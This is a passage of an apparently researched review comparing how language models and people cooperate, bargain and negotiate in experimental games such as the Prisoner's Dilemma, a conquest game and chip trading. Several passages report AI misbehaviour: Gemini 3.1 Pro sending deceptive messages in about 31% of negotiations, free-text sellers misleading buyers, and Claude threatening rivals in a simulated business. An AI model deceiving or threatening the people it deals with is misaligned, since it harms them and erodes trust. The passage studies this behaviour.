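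The other studies each cover a different part of the design, and they used models of very different ages.

### People chatting with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between March and June 2026, either with another person or with the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. They took the payoffs and the odds of another round from Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment. Everyone played seven games and knew whether their partner was an AI.

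| Partner | Chat | Person cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76% | 69% |

GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least about 90% of games, with or without chat, while people did so in only 50% to 65% of games without chat. The chat therefore worked mainly by changing what people expected. This is similar to Deutsch's view that self-interested players could trust each other once each knew how the other would play.

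People who distrusted GPT-5.2 when they exchanged no messages with it lost money as a result. Against a partner that cooperates until betrayed, always defecting earns 45 points less than cooperating in an average game. At 8 pence a point, that cost them £3.60 in the game the experimenters picked for payment.

Cooperation broke down in 64% of the silent games, compared with 27% of those with one chat and 32% of those with a chat before every round. The person defected first in 99.6% of the breakdowns in silent games, 82% of those in games with one chat and 95% of those in games with a chat before every round, so the model rarely started any escalation.

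In games without messages, GPT-5.2 almost always retaliated after a partner betrayed it, for 2.4 rounds on average and often until the game ended. People retaliated less. Anwar and Georgalos connect this to earlier evidence that GPT-4 was unforgiving, but GPT-5.2 and the people faced different partners. About 40% of people in these games played as if they had decided always to defect, and even a forgiving player would keep defecting against them. Tit-for-tat best fits GPT-5.2's play in the games without messages. This strategy copies the partner's last move, so it returns to cooperation as soon as the partner does.

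People seemed to use different strategies with GPT-5.2 than with other people. When they could chat before every round, the best-fitting strategy for 40% of people was tit-for-tat if the partner was a person and unconditional cooperation if it was GPT-5.2. These estimates are uncertain because the two strategies differ only after someone has defected, and only 16% of the rounds with GPT-5.2 followed a defection.

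The 8-point gap between the two kinds of partner is also uncertain, and it shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The pairs of people played in Birmingham and had 40 seconds to chat, while the people who chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster and had two or three minutes. The silent games were also played in Birmingham, but a change of laboratory is unlikely to explain a 35-point effect of chatting.

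No pairs of people played without talking, so the experiment doesn't show whether talk helps more with a person or with an AI. The larger gain that Dvorak and Fehrler found between people doesn't answer this either, because the wrong signals in their game made cooperation riskier and probably left more room for talk to help.

### Who made the threats

People wrote differently to GPT-5.2 than to each other. In the games with a chat before every round, they discussed payoffs in 14% of their chats with the model and 6% of their chats with a person. They discussed whether a player could be relied on in 12% and 2%, respectively. The median message between people was two words long, and none contained a threat or a conditional promise. People may have reasoned more with the model because it sent them long strategic messages, or because they had three times as long to type.

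GPT-5.2 made nearly all of the threats to punish a defection. Anwar and Georgalos report the rate of such threats for both speakers combined and for people alone, which implies that GPT-5.2 made one in about 95% of its chats before the first round, compared with 11% for people. With regular chats, the rates were about 64% and 2%.

These are conditional threats of the form "if you defect, I will defect next". Games with these threats had far more cooperation than games without messages, so counting threatening messages would have misrepresented how these games went. An agent that makes such a threat tells its partner what will happen after a betrayal and implies that cooperation is safe. In the road negotiations, players instead used threats to demand a bigger share.

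Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats. But their figures pool people with GPT-5.2. They include 108 cases in which a player had made a threat and the partner had defected, all from the games with regular chats. People made only about 14 threats in those games, so at least 94 of the 108 cases must have come from the model. The comparison covers only conditional promises, and the model made nearly all of those too. The finding is therefore about GPT-5.2, which kept its promises to cooperate but often did not punish a defection after threatening to. It remains unclear whether people do the same.

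### Alliances between players with secret goals

In the conquest game by O'Neill and colleagues, the players' objectives conflict much more sharply, since only one of the four players can win. Each player's secret goal is to capture two diagonally opposite regions. The four regions form only two such pairs, so any two players want either the same two regions or entirely different ones.

Forty people played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The researchers then put models in the same starting positions. The average in the table covers six models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and the older GPT-4.1 Mini.

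| | People | Average model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Offers accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |

People haggled more and gave away less than the models did. The paper's introduction puts people's deal rate at 73.5%, which differs from the figure given elsewhere, but both are well below the models' rate. The introduction also describes people as significantly less reliable than the models, but the difference is significant only against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference from the average model could easily be due to chance.

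Gemini 3.1 Pro won as often as people did and was the most accommodating player of all, so people's higher win rate may not be due to their toughness. Judging by its private reasoning, Gemini also sent a deceptive message in 31% of its negotiations, compared with 20% for the average model. The game didn't record people's private reasoning, so there is no comparable figure for them.

More deals didn't necessarily mean less conflict, because a deal in this game can be a plan to attack another player. In one published example, a player persuaded an ally to attack a third player with whom it also had an alliance.

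The models' instructions may partly explain why they agreed more readily than people. The prompt told them to form alliances and propose mutually beneficial deals, while people got the rules without tactical advice. When the researchers told models, in one sentence, to seek deals that favoured themselves, the share of offers accepted outright fell from 68.5% to 51.5%, which is below the human figure. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal stayed at about 95%, still above the human figure.

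### Trading without free text

A trading game without conversation can show whether models are accommodating before any messages influence them. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, ran such a game with 216 people, then repeated it with the May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player privately values each other colour at between 10 cents and $1 a chip.

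Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If the first player trades five blue chips for five green ones, the first gains $1.50 and the second gains $2. Players make nine proposals in all, each offering some chips of one colour for some of another. The other players can only accept or refuse.

The researchers also wrote a Bayesian program for the game. It starts with every possible set of private values, rules out those that don't fit what the other players accept or refuse, and proposes whatever trade has the highest expected gain for itself. Each group contained only one kind of player. These are the results with three colours:

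| | Share of possible gains achieved | Proposer's gain per accepted trade | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian program | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o matched people in total gains but bargained differently. It proposed trades that left little for itself, and other copies accepted them more often than people accepted each other's. People tended to offer about one chip for one chip, which looks fair but ignores how much each chip is worth. The Bayesian program asked for the most and was often refused, yet its groups did best. A refusal used up a turn but provoked no retaliation, so the program's hard bargaining did not lead to escalation.

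When every agent in a group is a copy of the same model, the group's results don't show how much an agent loses by conceding, because another copy receives what it gives away. GPT-4o would presumably have done worse in a group with two Bayesian programs, but the researchers didn't test mixed groups.

Some of these concessions may have been arithmetic mistakes rather than generosity. The models were instructed never to propose a trade that lost money, but in the two-colour game Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of 31 cents on its accepted proposals. People had a screen that calculated what their chips would be worth after a proposed trade, while the models had to calculate this themselves.

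Not every other model showed this pattern. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini proposed trading one chip for one chip in about 90% of their offers and gained almost nothing from them.

### Adding text to an offer

In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) let some pairs of players attach a message to each offer and limited others to sending only the numbers. They ran about 80,000 games between 13 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. In one kind of game, two players split a sum of money that loses value with each round. In another, they haggle over a price.

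The messages barely changed efficiency. When players split money, messages raised it by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on what the players knew and how long they had. In the price negotiations, messages lowered it by 0.1 to 2.0 points, mostly within the margin of error. The payoffs conflict in both games, so these results suggest that, for these models, messages added little to the effect of the offers.

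Free text did much more harm in a third game, in which a seller knows whether a product is good and a buyer doesn't. The seller earns the same from every sale, so in a single round it would always recommend the product, and the buyer should ignore the recommendation. Over 20 rounds, though, the seller can earn a reputation for honesty. When sellers used free text instead of a yes-or-no recommendation, buyers bought 9 to 19 percentage points fewer of the good products and, in three of the four versions, clearly more of the bad ones.

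Shapira and colleagues suggest that free text adds noise when there is a fact to report. A seller that can only answer yes or no builds up a record that a buyer can check, while one that writes a paragraph can praise a bad product without quite lying. In this case, messages do harm between agents with opposed interests through confusion or deception rather than rising demands.

The researchers also recruited 3,405 people online to play against Gemini 1.5 Flash. The results combine people's earnings from games with and without text, so they don't isolate the effect of messages. They do suggest that people aren't consistently tougher bargainers than models. When splitting money, people who made the first offer earned 6.6 points more than Gemini 1.5 Flash did in the same position, but people who received the first offer earned 17.1 points less. People did worse than every model in the price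 negotiations, both as buyers and as sellers, but better than every model in the persuasion game.

People seem to have given in to the model's first offer. When the model went first, the correlation between its offer and what it finally earned was 0.63. When a person went first, it was 0.18. But typical bonuses were only a few cents a game, so some people may have accepted early to finish sooner. The students and staff in the conquest game probably tried harder.

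### Whether models are generally accommodating

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed 15 studies and found that models are mostly fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to what game theory predicts. For example, Brookins and DeBacker (2023) found that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 37% for people.

The review supports a general rule less strongly than it appears to. Two of the 15 studies have no human data, and several others compare models with people from older experiments. Most of the named models date from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Teo also took much of the evidence from abstracts, which seldom report how large a difference is.

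Fairer play can also be the opposite of play that is closer to theory. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, the fairer choice is to cooperate, but theory predicts defection. A finding that models cooperate more than people, or that they defect more, could therefore count as part of the pattern, but only more cooperation describes an accommodating player.

The review also includes exceptions. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 3 cooperated less than people typically do. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 and other models did well in games that reward self-interest and poorly in games such as the Battle of the Sexes, where one player has to give way.

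*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test. Two players see disks on a board and, without communicating, each assign every disk to one of them. The chosen player gets the disk's value if they agree, but both lose 20% of it if they disagree. The researchers paired OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models with choices that university students had made in an earlier experiment.

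GPT-oss-120B played much like a simple program that gives each disk to the nearest player. It averaged 28.5 points, and its human partner averaged 32.0. Telling it to be greedy barely changed these averages, which became 27.3 and 31.5. GPT-oss-20B, a smaller model from the same developer, played with the same people and also earned about 28.5 with the ordinary prompt, but its human partner got only 18.8.

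The results of the public-goods games run by Seyedin and colleagues are even harder to fit to a general rule. Grok 3 gave almost nothing when it couldn't send messages and almost everything once it could write to the whole group, so a researcher who tested only Grok agents without messages would have concluded that language models are selfish. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, no model ever chose to concede.

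Several models from different years accept offers more readily than people do, and GPT-5.2 rarely betrays a partner first. This is how they tend to start when the rules leave room for a deal, but it doesn't predict what they will do when they would lose a lot by conceding or when another player has already harmed them.

### Possible causes

Developers train models to be helpful in conversation, which may make them reluctant to refuse. Qian and colleagues consider this a likely cause of GPT-4o's concessions, along with a learned dislike of unequal outcomes, though they say the real causes remain unclear. The explanation fits models that concede even when no one can send a message. It doesn't easily explain the behavior of Grok 3 or of the models in the nuclear crises, since they are assistants too. Training can affect behavior, because Claude stopped threatening its rivals in a simulated business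 after Anthropic left out part of its training. The most direct test would be to have a model play the same game before and after its assistant training, with the prompt unchanged.

Another possibility is that models repeat what people have written about these games. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* attributes models' usual cooperativeness to their knowledge of the games. Teo argues that models retrieve the textbook solution, while people depart from it because their time and attention are limited.

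Some of the review's own evidence doesn't fit Teo's version. The textbook solution to a single Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, yet GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people did. Perhaps it had learned the moral that writers usually draw from the game, that both players would be better off cooperating. GPT-4o conceded in Qian's trading game even though the game was new and no one had published a solution to it. GPT-5.2's cooperation does fit the textbook well, because steady cooperation is a sensible plan in a game that will probably continue.

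Copies of one model vary less than people do, which explains another part of the evidence. The people who played silently with GPT-5.2 included many who always defected and many who cooperated until betrayed, while about 90% of GPT-5.2's play fitted tit-for-tat. Running one model a hundred times is closer to questioning one person a hundred times than to questioning a hundred people. An apparent difference between models and people may therefore only be a difference between one unusual player and a varied group.

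Similar copies also settle more easily without talking. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family matched each other's choices more often because their answers varied less, which fits the silent Stag Hunts described earlier. Low variety doesn't explain why a model would be generous, though, because copies that all make greedy demands are just as similar.

Small changes to a prompt can also alter how competitive a model looks. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that the agent listed first in the prompt, "Agent 1", tended to defect constantly, while "Agent 2" cooperated more and responded more to its partner. Prompts in English produced the most constant defection. The paper suggests that English texts are more individualistic and Vietnamese texts more communal. But Vietnamese prompts produced the most unconditional cooperation in one analysis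 and the second most constant defection in another.

If being listed first can make an agent more aggressive, a comparison based on a single prompt can't establish how a model differs from people. Researchers could vary the order of the names and the wording of the instructions, then check whether the difference between models and people is larger than the differences between prompt versions.
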